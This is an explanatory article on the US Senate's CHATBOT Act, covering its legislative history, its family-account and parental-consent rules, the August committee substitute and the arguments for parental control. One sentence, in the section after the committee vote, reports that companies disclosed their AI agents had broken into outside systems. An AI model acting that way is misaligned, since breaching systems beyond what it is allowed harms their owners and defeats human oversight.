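# The CHATBOT Act: the US Senate bill on parental controls for AI chatbots

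## How the CHATBOT Act came about and where it stands

The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) is a US Senate bill that would give parents control over how their children use AI chatbots. Its name stands for Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology. Chatbot companies would have to offer family accounts that let parents read their children's conversations and limit their time, and children under 13 could use a chatbot only through such an account. Users aged 13 to 17 would need a parent's consent before opening an account. Senators Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas), Brian Schatz (Democrat, Hawaii), John Curtis (Republican, Utah) and Adam Schiff (Democrat, California) introduced the bill on 28 April 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, approved an amended version on 5 August. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a vote in the full Senate, and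 the bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

### Chatbots and the minors who use them

An AI chatbot is software that holds open-ended conversations. Older customer-service bots picked from prepared answers, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write each reply with a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Nobody at the company reads a reply before the user does. A company can train the model to behave better, filter its replies, or restrict who uses it and for how long. The CHATBOT Act relies mostly on restricting who uses chatbots and for how long.

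A companion chatbot is one designed or used to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Character.AI and Replika built their businesses on such chatbots. But a teenager can also confide in a general assistant that a school recommended for homework, without any change to the software, so it is hard to distinguish companion chatbots from other chatbots in law.

In their one-page summary of the bill, Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), the sponsors write that a majority of American teenagers and "a large percentage of children" now report using chatbots. Surveys support the claim about teenagers. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 64 percent used chatbots and about three in ten used them every day. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers about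 companion chatbots and found that 72 percent had tried one and about half used one regularly. The 72 percent is higher than Pew's figure for chatbots of every kind, but the surveys used different questions and samples, and Common Sense Media counted anyone who had ever tried a companion. Neither survey included children under 13, for whom the bill is strictest, and the sponsors give no figure for their "large percentage".

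### What the law already requires

A federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), already gives parents some control over data about children under 13. It covers online services aimed at these children and any other service whose operator actually knows that a user is under 13. These companies must tell parents what they collect and get verifiable parental consent before collecting a child's personal information. The method of consent must be reasonably designed to show that the person consenting is the child's parent. A signed form, card payment or video call can meet this standard, but a ticked box is not enough. Parents may then inspect the information a company holds on their child, order its deletion and forbid further collection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rules and enforces them alongside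 state attorneys general.

COPPA covers only children under 13. It regulates data, so it does not govern what a chatbot writes to a child or how long the conversation runs. A general-audience company can also avoid most of its requirements by barring under-13s in its terms of service. A ten-year-old who enters a false birth year then gets an ordinary account, unless the company actually learns the child's age. The CHATBOT Act applies COPPA's central mechanism, parental consent, to older children. The official long title in U.S. Congress' *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026) refers to family accounts for children and "verifiable parental consent for teens".

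### How a Senate bill becomes law

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee that handles its subject, and most bills go no further. If the chair wants to advance a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on it. The sponsors often offer a substitute, an amendment that replaces the whole text. If the committee votes in favour, it orders the bill reported. The chair then files the bill with the Senate, with or without a written report, and it goes on the calendar of bills that the full Senate can consider.

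A bill on the Senate calendar can pass in minutes by unanimous consent if no senator objects. If one does, the majority leader has to set aside floor time for the bill, and 60 of the 100 senators must normally vote to end debate before a simple majority can pass it. The House must then pass the same text, or the two chambers must settle their differences and vote again. The bill then becomes law if the president signs it or a two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides a veto.

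### From the 2025 hearing to the committee vote

Bereaved parents put chatbots on the Senate's agenda. On 16 September 2025, a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, heard testimony from Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia. Each had a teenage son who died by suicide after months of talking with a chatbot, and each had sued the company behind it. On 28 October, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 3062, the GUARD Act. That version would bar minors from using companion chatbots.

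Cruz and the three other sponsors introduced the CHATBOT Act two days before the Judiciary Committee approved Hawley's bill. They chose a milder remedy and a different committee. In the Senate Commerce Committee's release, *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*, Cruz spoke of parents left "in the dark", and Schatz mentioned reports that chatbots had encouraged children to hurt themselves. The bill as announced included family accounts, parental consent, limits on manipulative design, a ban on targeted advertising to children, and further study of possible harms.

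Meanwhile, the House was working on a much broader bill. Its Energy and Commerce Committee had combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it in March on a party-line vote. In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a compromise that added privacy protections for minors and let states keep stricter laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) presents the compromise as a response to Democratic concerns about privacy and state laws. On 29 June the House passed the revised bill by 267 votes to 117 under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The bill received 11 votes more than it needed.

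Like the Senate bill, the House's KIDS Act would make chatbot companies build parental controls. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), it would also require new controls for online games and for direct and disappearing messages, and would have platforms adopt "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drug sales. A late revision removed a requirement for verifiable parental consent for the bill's safeguards and parental tools, so the Senate bill relies on formal consent in a way that the House bill does not.

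The House and Senate are divided over a duty of care, which has little to do with chatbots. This legal duty would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. Many senators want one, and the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would impose it on social media companies. The House stripped that provision from its package, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who leads on KOSA, opposed the House text, as did Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. The White House had added a complication earlier in June by offering to support KOSA and other online safety laws if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026).

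Curtis and Schiff also backed a separate chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855), which Curtis unveiled on 23 June with Schiff as lead cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes its aim as a federal framework for safety and privacy as well as parental control, prompted by children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. Six weeks later, some of the same ideas came up in the Commerce Committee.

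The markup took place on 5 August. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that parents who had lost children sat in the room with placards showing the children's pictures. The Senate Commerce Committee's own record, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, lists the CHATBOT Act among four bills that members approved by voice vote. They adopted a substitute from Cruz, Schatz and Curtis, and modified versions of two amendments by Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat.

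The substitute no longer left everything to parents, because it added duties for companies that were not in the April announcement. According to Cruz's summary, companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from giving minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if there is a family account, notify the parents. Senator Curtis's office claimed credit for these additions. It noted that other SAFE KIDS priorities, including a ban on advertising to children through chatbots, had gone into the Youth AI Privacy Act, a separate bill by Ed Markey of Massachusetts that the committee approved the same day.

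The Senate Commerce Committee claimed "unanimous support" in its release, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, and Birnbaum (2026) likewise reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the bills passed unanimously. A voice vote leaves no list of names, so a senator with doubts could have kept quiet without consequence. But the same members split 15 to 13 along party lines that day over the SCREEN Act, a bill on age checks for pornography sites, and they could have forced a recorded vote on the CHATBOT Act too if they had wanted one. The lack of recorded opposition is therefore probably real evidence of agreement in the committee, though not necessarily of enthusiasm.

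Outside support looks slightly smaller than in April. The Senate Commerce Committee named 23 supporting groups when the bill was introduced, from the American Federation of Teachers to Concerned Women for America. The August list has 18. The five missing groups include the Abundance Institute and the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission. The committee gave no reason, and a group may be missing only because nobody asked it about the new text.

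### After the committee vote

Cruz told the committee's members that the next steps were passage on the Senate floor and continued negotiation with the House. Neither has visibly happened. In August 2026 Modern Action, an unofficial bill tracker, listed the committee's order to report the bill, with a substitute, as its latest action. No later step appears in coverage up to 1 December 2026, including a filed committee report, a floor vote, a deal with the House on chatbots or a larger package containing the bill. By comparison, S. 3062 has been on the Senate calendar since 11 May, eleven days after its committee vote, according to the tracker Congress Docket. A place on the calendar means little by itself, because dozens of other bills are waiting there.

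Shortly before the Senate left for the election recess, Blumenthal asked for unanimous consent to pass KOSA, another children's online safety bill. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). KOSA had 75 cosponsors by Cruz's count, but one objection was enough to block the request. The CHATBOT Act would face the same risk, since free-speech and privacy groups also oppose measures of its kind.

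Talks between the House and Senate had not got far either. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who wants a minimum age for social media, told reporters on 9 October that she knew of no negotiations on a minimum age during the recess. She said House Energy and Commerce staff had met their Senate counterparts on several issues, and that children's online safety was "probably one of them". She hoped for a compromise package after the election. Such a package remains the most likely way for chatbot provisions to pass this year, but its parental controls could as easily come from the KIDS Act as from the CHATBOT Act.

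AI policy had also moved on to other dangers. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, and companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month dominated by the question of whether to slow the most advanced AI, and reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Those bills had different opponents from the CHATBOT Act but competed with it for floor time and for the attention of the senators who would have to press for it.

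### The new Congress

Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so S. 4407 will expire when the next one convenes on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it. If it expires, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under a new number, and the committee would have to vote on it again. The same applies to the KIDS Act, even though the House has passed it. This already happened to KOSA, which the Senate passed by 91 votes to 3 in the previous Congress but the House never voted on. Its sponsors had to start over, and the new version did not clear the Commerce Committee until August 2026.

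All four sponsors will remain in the Senate, since none faced re-election in 2026, and two of them will move into the majority. Democrats won both chambers in November, by 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Cruz will therefore lose the chair of the Commerce Committee and the power to decide which bills get a markup. By seniority, the post would fall to Cantwell. At the August markup, Cantwell spoke of the CHATBOT Act's time limits and its switches for notifications and rewards, but mainly demanded that the companies take more responsibility. A Democratic chair might well take up the bill's family accounts and add heavier duties for the companies.

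Cruz and Curtis would keep some leverage. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, so 56 Democrats would still need Republican votes to pass a reintroduced bill, unless it passed without objection. It would also need President Trump's signature. The bill already has two Republican sponsors, which gives it an advantage there over most AI bills.

It is harder to judge whether the new Congress will take up chatbots for children early. The Democrats' first announced plans are mostly about oversight. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists promises to investigate AI companies, the chipmaker Nvidia, data centres and government surveillance, among other targets. Senate Democrats were also debating how to set limits on AI quickly, and one proposal was a special committee to do this, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated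 Press, 2026). Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel in their own chamber because it would take AI bills away from them. If the Senate created such a committee, a new CHATBOT Act might not go back to the committee that approved the old one.

State legislatures are already considering their own chatbot bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 in 37 states this year. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to offer parental controls, maintain crisis protocols and undergo outside child safety audits.

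## What the bill would require of chatbot companies

The bill's original text, which the sponsors sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in April, still describes how the family accounts would work in the most detail. The sponsors say the August substitute keeps those accounts and the parental consent requirement for teens.

### Coverage in the introduced text

As introduced, the bill would apply to any public-facing website, online service or app that provides an AI chatbot "as its primary function". It defines a chatbot as AI that accepts open-ended input, holds a conversation and gives unscripted replies. ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Replika fit this definition.

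The definition leaves out software limited to a narrow purpose, such as customer service, a business's own operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis "related to source information". An airline's booking assistant would be exempt, as would a tool that only summarises documents its user uploads. It also leaves out educational products that mainly provide information or instruction for building "any knowledge, skill, or craft". A dedicated maths tutor would probably be exempt, but a general assistant would not be, even if a teenager used it only for maths, because the exemption depends on the limits of the software.

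Some companies could argue that they are exempt. The maker of a chatbot for emotional wellbeing might claim that coaching anxious teenagers is a narrow, specified purpose. A court could answer that a confidant for teenagers is nothing like the listed purposes, which all concern work or technical help. But the list only gives examples, so the company would have an arguable case. The maker of an app for practising Spanish with characters who chat like friends might claim the educational exemption.

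The words "primary function" probably matter more, because many minors use chatbots inside products that mainly do something else, such as Meta's assistant in Instagram, My AI in Snapchat, and the conversational mode in Google's search engine. People open Instagram mostly for posts and messages, so on an ordinary reading Instagram is not covered, and the bill would not require Meta to give parents any controls over the chatbot inside it. Meta's separate AI app would be covered, even if the same model wrote the replies in both places. The FTC could argue that a chatbot with its own button and screen is itself an "online service" whose primary function is conversation. The introduced text has no test for settling this, such as the share of time users spend with the chatbot. A company that disliked the family account rules would have a reason to move its chatbot into a larger app.

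Two related Senate bills avoid the problem. Ed Markey's substitute for the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) covers anyone who makes an AI chatbot available to users, whatever else the product does. Curtis and Schiff's *SAFE KIDS Act* does the same and requires "AI chatbot" to be interpreted broadly. The CHATBOT Act's narrower wording therefore looks deliberate, though its sponsors have not explained it.

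### Accounts for children and teens in the introduced text

Section 3 would require a company that knows someone is under 13 to make them use a family account before they can use its chatbot. A parent could not agree to an ordinary account instead. This knowledge could be "fairly implied" by the circumstances, but the bill would not expressly require companies to check ages.

The bill does not clearly say who sets up the family account. Section 3 requires "an individual" to create one, and a later clause refers to a child who "has not created a family account", which reads as if the child creates it alone. According to the sponsors' one-page summary, any minor would need verifiable parental consent before opening an account, but the bill as introduced requires this only for teens. COPPA, which the bill leaves in force, fills much of the gap because it already requires companies to get a parent's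 consent before they collect a young child's personal information.

Section 4 covers teens. Before a known teen opens an account, the company must notify a parent directly, obtain verifiable parental consent and offer the parent a family account. The parent can accept the family account, consent to an ordinary account with locked settings, or refuse. A parent can later withdraw consent, and the company must then suspend, delete or otherwise disable the account. One parent's consent is enough, and the text has no rule for parents who disagree.

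When the law took effect, companies would also have to close the existing account of any known child without a family account and any known teen without parental consent. They would have to delete the user's personal data immediately, but for 90 days the user or a parent could request a copy in a form that both people and computers can read. The deletion duty is "subject to" the right to a copy, so a company would presumably keep the data for 90 days and then delete it, but no clause states this outright. After that, it could keep only a record that it had closed the account and the minimum needed to show compliance.

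If a parent refuses consent and a teenager's existing account is closed, the parent might be able to use the right to a copy to obtain the teenager's conversations, even though a parent who consents to an ordinary account gets no access to them. The bill defines personal data as COPPA does, to include information about a child that a company combines with an identifier such as a name or email address. That could well include what a teenager has confided to a chatbot.

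The introduced text also has no clear rule for teens whose age a company discovers late. The consent duty applies before a teen opens an account, and the closure duty applies to accounts that exist when the law takes effect. If a 15-year-old opened an account after that date with a false birth year and the company later learned her age, it would probably have to lock her settings, because that duty covers any teen user without a family account. The text does not expressly require the company to seek consent then or close the account. A ten-year-old in the same position would lose access until there was a family account, because section 3 governs access itself.

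A family account stops being compulsory when the child turns 13, but the bill does not make clear whether the teenager could then leave it without a parent's agreement. It also does not make clear what happens to the chat log when the user turns 18.

### What a parent could control under the introduced text

Section 5 lists the controls every family account must include. The company must set each control to its most protective setting by default, explain it in terms an ordinary consumer can understand, and give parents and minors an easy way to report violations. If a teen has parental consent but no family account, the company must apply some of the same settings and lock them.

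| Control | Family account | Teen account without a family account |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or other time limit | Most protective limit at first; parent can change it | Locked at the most protective limit |
| Rewards and badges for use | Off at first; parent can allow them | Locked off |
| Notifications and push alerts | Off at first; parent can allow them | Locked off |
| Payments inside the chatbot | Off at first; parent can allow them | Locked off |
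| Messages that the user did not prompt | Off at first; parent can allow them | Locked off |
| Label stating that the chatbot is AI | On at first; parent can change it and set the interval | Locked on |
| How long the chatbot remembers | Strictest preset level at first; parent can change it | No limit required |
| Full chat log, with tools to analyse it | Parent has access | No parental access |
| Alerts when a minor tries to get round a control | Parent can receive them | None required |

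A language model does not remember a user from one day to the next on its own. The company's software supplies the conversation so far, often with notes from earlier conversations, and the model writes its reply from that. The memory setting would let a parent limit this material by number of messages or length of time, after which the company would have to delete it from the chatbot's memory. The company would also have to offer several preset levels that balance protection against usefulness.

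The sponsors want the limit because, they say, prolonged conversations make chatbots more likely to drift into unsafe behaviour. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary also says that time and memory limits would work "without impacting chatbot functionality". That is hard to reconcile with the preset levels, which exist because a shorter memory makes a chatbot less useful. For example, a chatbot that no longer remembers last week's French lessons has to ask again what the student knows.

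The summary also describes all the safeguards as locked for teens without family accounts, but the introduced text does not lock the memory limit. Section 4 locks only the privacy and account settings listed in one paragraph of section 5, and the memory limit is in the next paragraph. This may be a drafting slip, but it would mean that a chatbot could remember everything these teens had told it, even though their notification settings were locked.

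The bill would require companies to give parents access to "a full record" of conversations and activity, so a company would have to keep material in the chat log even after it was deleted from the chatbot's memory. The bill sets no expiry date for log entries. It also does not limit the record to conversations held after the parent opened the family account, so the parent could perhaps read a teenager's earlier messages.

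A heavy user can produce hundreds of pages of chat in a month, which few parents would read. The bill would therefore also require the company to provide features that let parents "monitor, analyze, and understand, at scale" what the log contains. It leaves the form of these features to the company. A search box or a weekly summary written by another AI model might be enough, though parents would learn very different things from each.

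The bill as introduced does not expressly require companies to tell minors that a parent can read the log. The advance explanation of the controls goes to the parent. Curtis and Schiff's SAFE KIDS Act would require companies to tell children, in language suited to their age, that a parent might receive crisis notifications.

The bill as introduced would require companies to let parents receive alerts when a child tries to evade the controls, for example by getting around a time limit. A company would have no duty to alert a parent if a child wrote about wanting to die, though the parent might find the message in the log, perhaps days later. The August substitute added a duty to notify parents in such cases.

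### What "most protective" means for a time limit

The most protective setting for rewards, notifications, payments and unprompted messages is clearly "off". The answer is less obvious for a time limit. If "most protective" is read literally, the limit is zero minutes, because a chatbot cannot harm a child who cannot use it. In a family account this would be a nuisance, since the parent would have to choose a limit before the child could start. For a teen without a family account it would be absurd, because the company would have to lock the limit at zero and the teen could never use the account the parent had consented to.

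A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the separate option of consent without a family account pointless. It is harder to say what should replace zero. The default must be "the option" that protects most, which suggests the strictest of the options the company chooses to offer. Suppose one company's shortest limit is 15 minutes a day and a competitor's is four hours. Both would comply by starting minors at their shortest limit, and the competitor would be no worse off for omitting stricter options. The AI label raises the same question on a smaller scale, since the most protective setting could be to show it every ten minutes, every minute or all the time.

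The FTC could sue a company if it considered the company's shortest time limit too long, and a judgment might then give other companies a standard. But the introduced text does not direct the agency to write rules or recommend a figure. Before the August markup, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, objected to the CHATBOT Act and other children's bills partly because it found their standards vague, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The time limit is a fair example of that vagueness.

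Critics also warn that the bill would "lock default settings", in the words of *The Senate’s CHATBOT ACT could undermine privacy and free speech*, a briefing from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. In the introduced text, the lock applies only to teens without family accounts, but it gives their parents a reason to open one. To allow a 17-year-old homework reminders, for instance, a parent must open a family account, which comes with access to the chat log. The parent need not read the log, but the teenager has no way of knowing whether they do.

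### Advertising in the introduced text

Section 6 would bar companies from using a known minor's personal data for targeted advertising. Companies could still show minors ads based on the general content of the service, or on the user's age if the ads suited a young audience. They could also measure how well the ads worked.

The definition of targeted advertising also leaves out advertisements "in response to the most recent prompt". If a 14-year-old asks how to get rid of acne, the company could show an advertisement for a skin cream beside the answer. It could not use the same message to choose an advertisement the next day. Search engines have long matched advertisements to the current search, but people tell chatbots things that they would not type into a search box, so the most recent prompt can be very personal.

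Markey's bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, goes much further. It would ban all advertising to known minors through a chatbot. It would also bar companies from letting the chatbot recommend a product if a financial connection with the seller materially affected the recommendation. This second rule covers advertising worked into the chatbot's replies, which the CHATBOT Act as introduced covers only when personal data is involved.

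### Enforcement, studies and start date in the introduced text

The FTC would enforce every part of the bill as introduced. A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, so the agency could seek civil penalties even for a first offence. The FTC set the maximum at $53,088 per violation in January 2025, and the law provides for yearly inflation adjustments. The bill contains no rule for counting violations. If each account opened without consent counted as one violation, a thousand such accounts could in theory cost a company about $53 million.

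State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents, but only over violations of sections 3 and 4, which contain the account, consent, closure and deletion rules. They would have to notify the FTC, normally before filing, and could not sue a company while the FTC had its own case against it over the same violation. The bill would not give parents a right to sue.

States may be able to enforce the parental controls in section 5 indirectly, even though section 5 is not on the list of sections they can enforce. Section 3 requires a family account "that meets the requirements described in section 5", and section 4 uses the same words for the account that companies must offer to parents of teens. If a company left the chat log out of its family accounts, a state could argue that the company had never provided the account that section 3 requires, and a court might accept this. The advertising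 ban in section 6 has no such link, so only the FTC could enforce it.

The introduced text would also order two studies. The National Science Foundation would examine how chatbots affect young people's relationships and social needs, including what happens when a chatbot agrees with them too readily. The deadlines conflict, because the foundation would have two years from enactment to conduct the study but only one year to send Congress the findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on how many parents had adopted family accounts, how far companies complied and how well each control worked. It would also examine how many messages, or how much time, pass before a chatbot departs from its intended behaviour, and would recommend memory settings.

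The law would take effect one year after enactment, and the Government Accountability Office would then have up to two years to give its advice. Until then, parents would have to choose memory limits without that advice. Companies would have to design the preset levels before anyone had studied them.

### Four young users under the introduced text

Suppose the introduced text is in force and the companies know the ages of four users.

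Under the bill, a 12-year-old could not use ChatGPT without a family account, even if both his parents approved of an ordinary one. This would apply whether or not he logged in, because section 3 covers any "individual" whom the company knows to be a child. Every control on the family account would start at its strictest setting. His parents could relax the controls one by one, read everything he writes and receive an alert if he tried to switch something back on. If he had an ordinary account before the law took effect, the company would have to close it and delete his data, and he or his parents would have 90 days to ask for a copy.

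If a 15-year-old asks for an account and her mother consents but declines a family account, the girl gets no notifications, rewards, payments or unprompted messages, and she sees a label reminding her that she is talking to AI. Her time limit is locked at the "most protective" setting, though what that means is not yet settled. Her mother cannot read the conversations or relax the settings. The mother can withdraw her consent, which disables the account, or open a family account later. If she opens a family account, the log may include what her daughter wrote earlier, when no parent could see it.

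A 16-year-old's father chooses a family account. The boy starts with the same strict settings, but his father can extend the time limit, allow notifications and let the chatbot remember more. His father can also read the full log, and the boy cannot opt out of that. The boy may end up with a more useful chatbot than the 15-year-old has, but much less privacy.

Almost nothing in the introduced text applies to a 17-year-old who uses a chatbot without logging in, as ChatGPT has allowed since 2024. The bill requires parental consent only for opening an account, and it defines a "user" as someone with an account or profile. She therefore has no time limit, no compulsory AI label and no parent who can see her conversations, even if her first message gives her age. The advertising ban does not protect her either, since it covers only data about users. A service may offer less to people who have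 not logged in, and may not remember them between visits, but a teenager whose parent refuses consent could simply log out and keep using the chatbot. Markey's bill does not define users by their accounts, so its protections could apply to her if the company knew her age.

### The August substitute

The sponsors have described the duties that the substitute added in slightly different ways, and the differences affect what companies would have to do.

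According to the Office of Senator John Curtis, the substitute prohibits companies from providing obscene material to minors and from materially assisting a minor in planning or attempting suicide. The Senate Commerce Committee describes a duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent these things. Cruz also spoke of reasonable efforts at the markup, so the committee's description is probably closer to the substitute's wording. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and no filter catches everything, so a company might breach a flat prohibition with a single bad reply. Under a duty of reasonable efforts, it could defend itself by showing how it had trained, tested and filtered the chatbot.

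Cruz's remarks, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, also differ from the committee's announcement on suicide. He spoke of chatbots "facilitating suicidal ideation", or suicidal thoughts, while the announcement refers to materially assisting suicide. Assistance suggests something concrete, such as describing a method or helping to write a note. A chatbot that agreed with a teenager that life was hopeless might facilitate suicidal thoughts without giving that kind of help, and companies would find this much harder to detect.

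The rule on obscene material may cover less than parents expect. In US law, sexual material is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Much sexual role play with a 14-year-old might not meet that definition. The SAFE KIDS Act more broadly bans chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct, but Curtis's list of what the committee took from his bill mentions only obscene material.

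Cruz and Curtis's office agree that companies would have to direct suicidal minors to crisis services, but they differ on when companies would have to notify parents. Cruz says companies would notify parents when the minor is connected to a family account. Curtis's office says they would have to notify a parent or guardian as soon as feasibly possible when a minor asks about suicide, and mentions no such condition. For the 15-year-old whose mother consented but declined a family account, Cruz's version would not require the company to tell the mother, even though it may well have her contact details from the consent process. His version is more likely to be right, because the duty in the SAFE KIDS Act also applies only to children with parental settings or a link to a parent's account.

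That duty has an exception when there is reason to believe, under standards set by the FTC, that telling a parent would not be in the child's interest. An obvious example is a child whose parent is violent. Neither Cruz nor Curtis has said whether the substitute includes this exception.

The August substitute also requires regular disclosures that the chatbot is AI. The introduced text let parents turn the label off in a family account, so the substitute appears to have made it compulsory. Curtis's office does not say how often the disclosures must appear. The SAFE KIDS Act would require a notice at least every 30 minutes, while the Youth AI Privacy Act would require one at the start of each conversation and again when a minor returns after 24 hours.

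The committee's record lists Andy Kim's two amendments only by number, and neither Cruz nor Curtis has described their contents. A week before the markup, Kim announced his own bill on companion chatbots. According to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (2026), it would bar these chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves, impersonating licensed professionals or engaging minors in romantic conversation. His amendments may have drawn on that bill, though this is a guess.

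Some parts of the introduced text clearly remain in the bill. Cruz's remarks and the committee's announcement both mention family accounts and consent for teens. Liu reported that Cantwell said at the markup that parents could limit time and turn off notifications and rewards. It is less clear whether the settings are still locked. Cruz said that the most protective settings would apply to teen accounts "by default", which could mean that someone can now change them.

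The chat log provision is probably still in the bill too, since Cruz said that family accounts would let parents "oversee their child's activity", though neither he nor the committee's announcement mentioned reading conversations. The advertising ban is less likely to remain, because the sponsors listed it in April but left it out of their August summaries, and Curtis's office attributes the limits on advertising and data to Markey's bill. The sponsors may have moved these rules to avoid duplication. If so, and Congress passed only the CHATBOT Act, companies could target advertisements at teens unless another law stopped them.

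The committee argued about the memory limit while debating Markey's bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act. Under that bill, a chatbot could normally use a minor's personal data only until 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. A parent could extend this to 30 days at most. The CHATBOT Act as introduced set no maximum. Cruz defended this at the markup, arguing that a longer memory helps with language learning, for example. Markey replied that long-running personalised conversations could deepen a child's attachment to a chatbot and weaken its safeguards.

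Reports conflict on whether Cruz's amendment removed the 30-day maximum. LaCasse, in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*, reported that it did, by 15 votes to 13, while Broadband Breakfast reported that the maximum stayed. According to its record, the committee adopted a Cruz amendment in modified form, but the only 15–13 vote listed was on the SCREEN Act. LaCasse may have attached the wrong tally to the amendment, and the modification may have been a compromise. If the maximum survived and both bills became law, a parent could not get a longer memory by choosing it under the CHATBOT Act, because the company would still have to obey Markey's limit.

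## The case for the bill: parents should decide

The sponsors believe parents should make the decisions about their children's use of chatbots. Cruz used this argument to defend longer chatbot memories at the August markup, and supporters apply the same reasoning to time limits, notifications and whether a teenager should have an account.

### Why parents

Supporters' first argument is that parents cannot see what their children discuss with chatbots. If a child has a worrying friend, a teacher or another parent may notice and say something, but nobody else takes part in a chatbot conversation, so a parent may hear about it only from the child. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, complains in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026) that parents have "almost no tools" for dealing with the technology. The chat log would let them see what a child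 has discussed even if the child does not tell them.

The sponsors' one-page summary gives no figures on how much parents already know. The National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,511 parents of public school pupils, and 56 percent said their child used chatbots such as ChatGPT, though these parents may not have known what their children wrote. A higher share of teenagers, 64 percent, told Pew that they used chatbots, but this does not show that parents underestimate the use, because the NPU poll also covered parents of much younger children.

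Families also differ. One 14-year-old may use a chatbot to practise Spanish, while another has stopped seeing friends and talks to it all evening. A federal rule has to treat them alike. The chatbot company can see their messages but knows little about the rest of their lives, and it may earn more if they keep talking. Parents are more likely to know whether their child needs a limit. The Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission holds as a principle that parents, "not government or private companies", have the fundamental responsibility for bringing up children.

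Cruz also differs from Hawley on this point. Hawley's GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots even with their parents' permission, while the CHATBOT Act would let parents decide. Mollenkamp reports in *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom* that Cruz voted for Hawley's bill in the Judiciary Committee but said it needed revisions, and described its ban as covering all chatbots. Critics told her that the bill's broad definition of a companion might support that reading.

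The sponsors do not always leave the choice to parents, though. Cruz and Schatz also reintroduced the Kids Off Social Media Act. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, promotes that bill as meeting parents "where they're at", but it would bar children under 13 from social media accounts even if their parents approved. The CHATBOT Act would also deny a 12-year-old an ordinary account, whatever the child's parents wanted. Cruz could reasonably answer that chatbots have more educational value than social media, but Congress would then be making part of the decision for parents.

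### Defaults, consent and the courts

Many parents are busy, and some will never open a settings page. The bill's protective defaults would still apply in these families, and people tend to leave defaults alone. If a parent ignores the request for consent, the child should not get an account.

The defaults are probably the best part of the supporters' case because they require so little of parents, whereas the chat log helps a child only after someone reads it. But the defaults mostly limit features that prolong use. They do not stop a chatbot from giving a bad answer to a frightened child, so the duties on suicide and obscene material in the August substitute matter too.

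Supporters can also point out that parental consent is an old idea in American law. COPPA's requirement ends when a child turns 13, although the child is hardly safer then than the day before. The text that the sponsors sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in April borrows COPPA's definition of consent. A company that made the reasonable efforts COPPA requires to notify parents and obtain their consent would also satisfy the bill's rules for teens. Companies that already have a consent system for young children could therefore extend it to teenagers. They would not have to demand government-issued identification from the teen or the parent.

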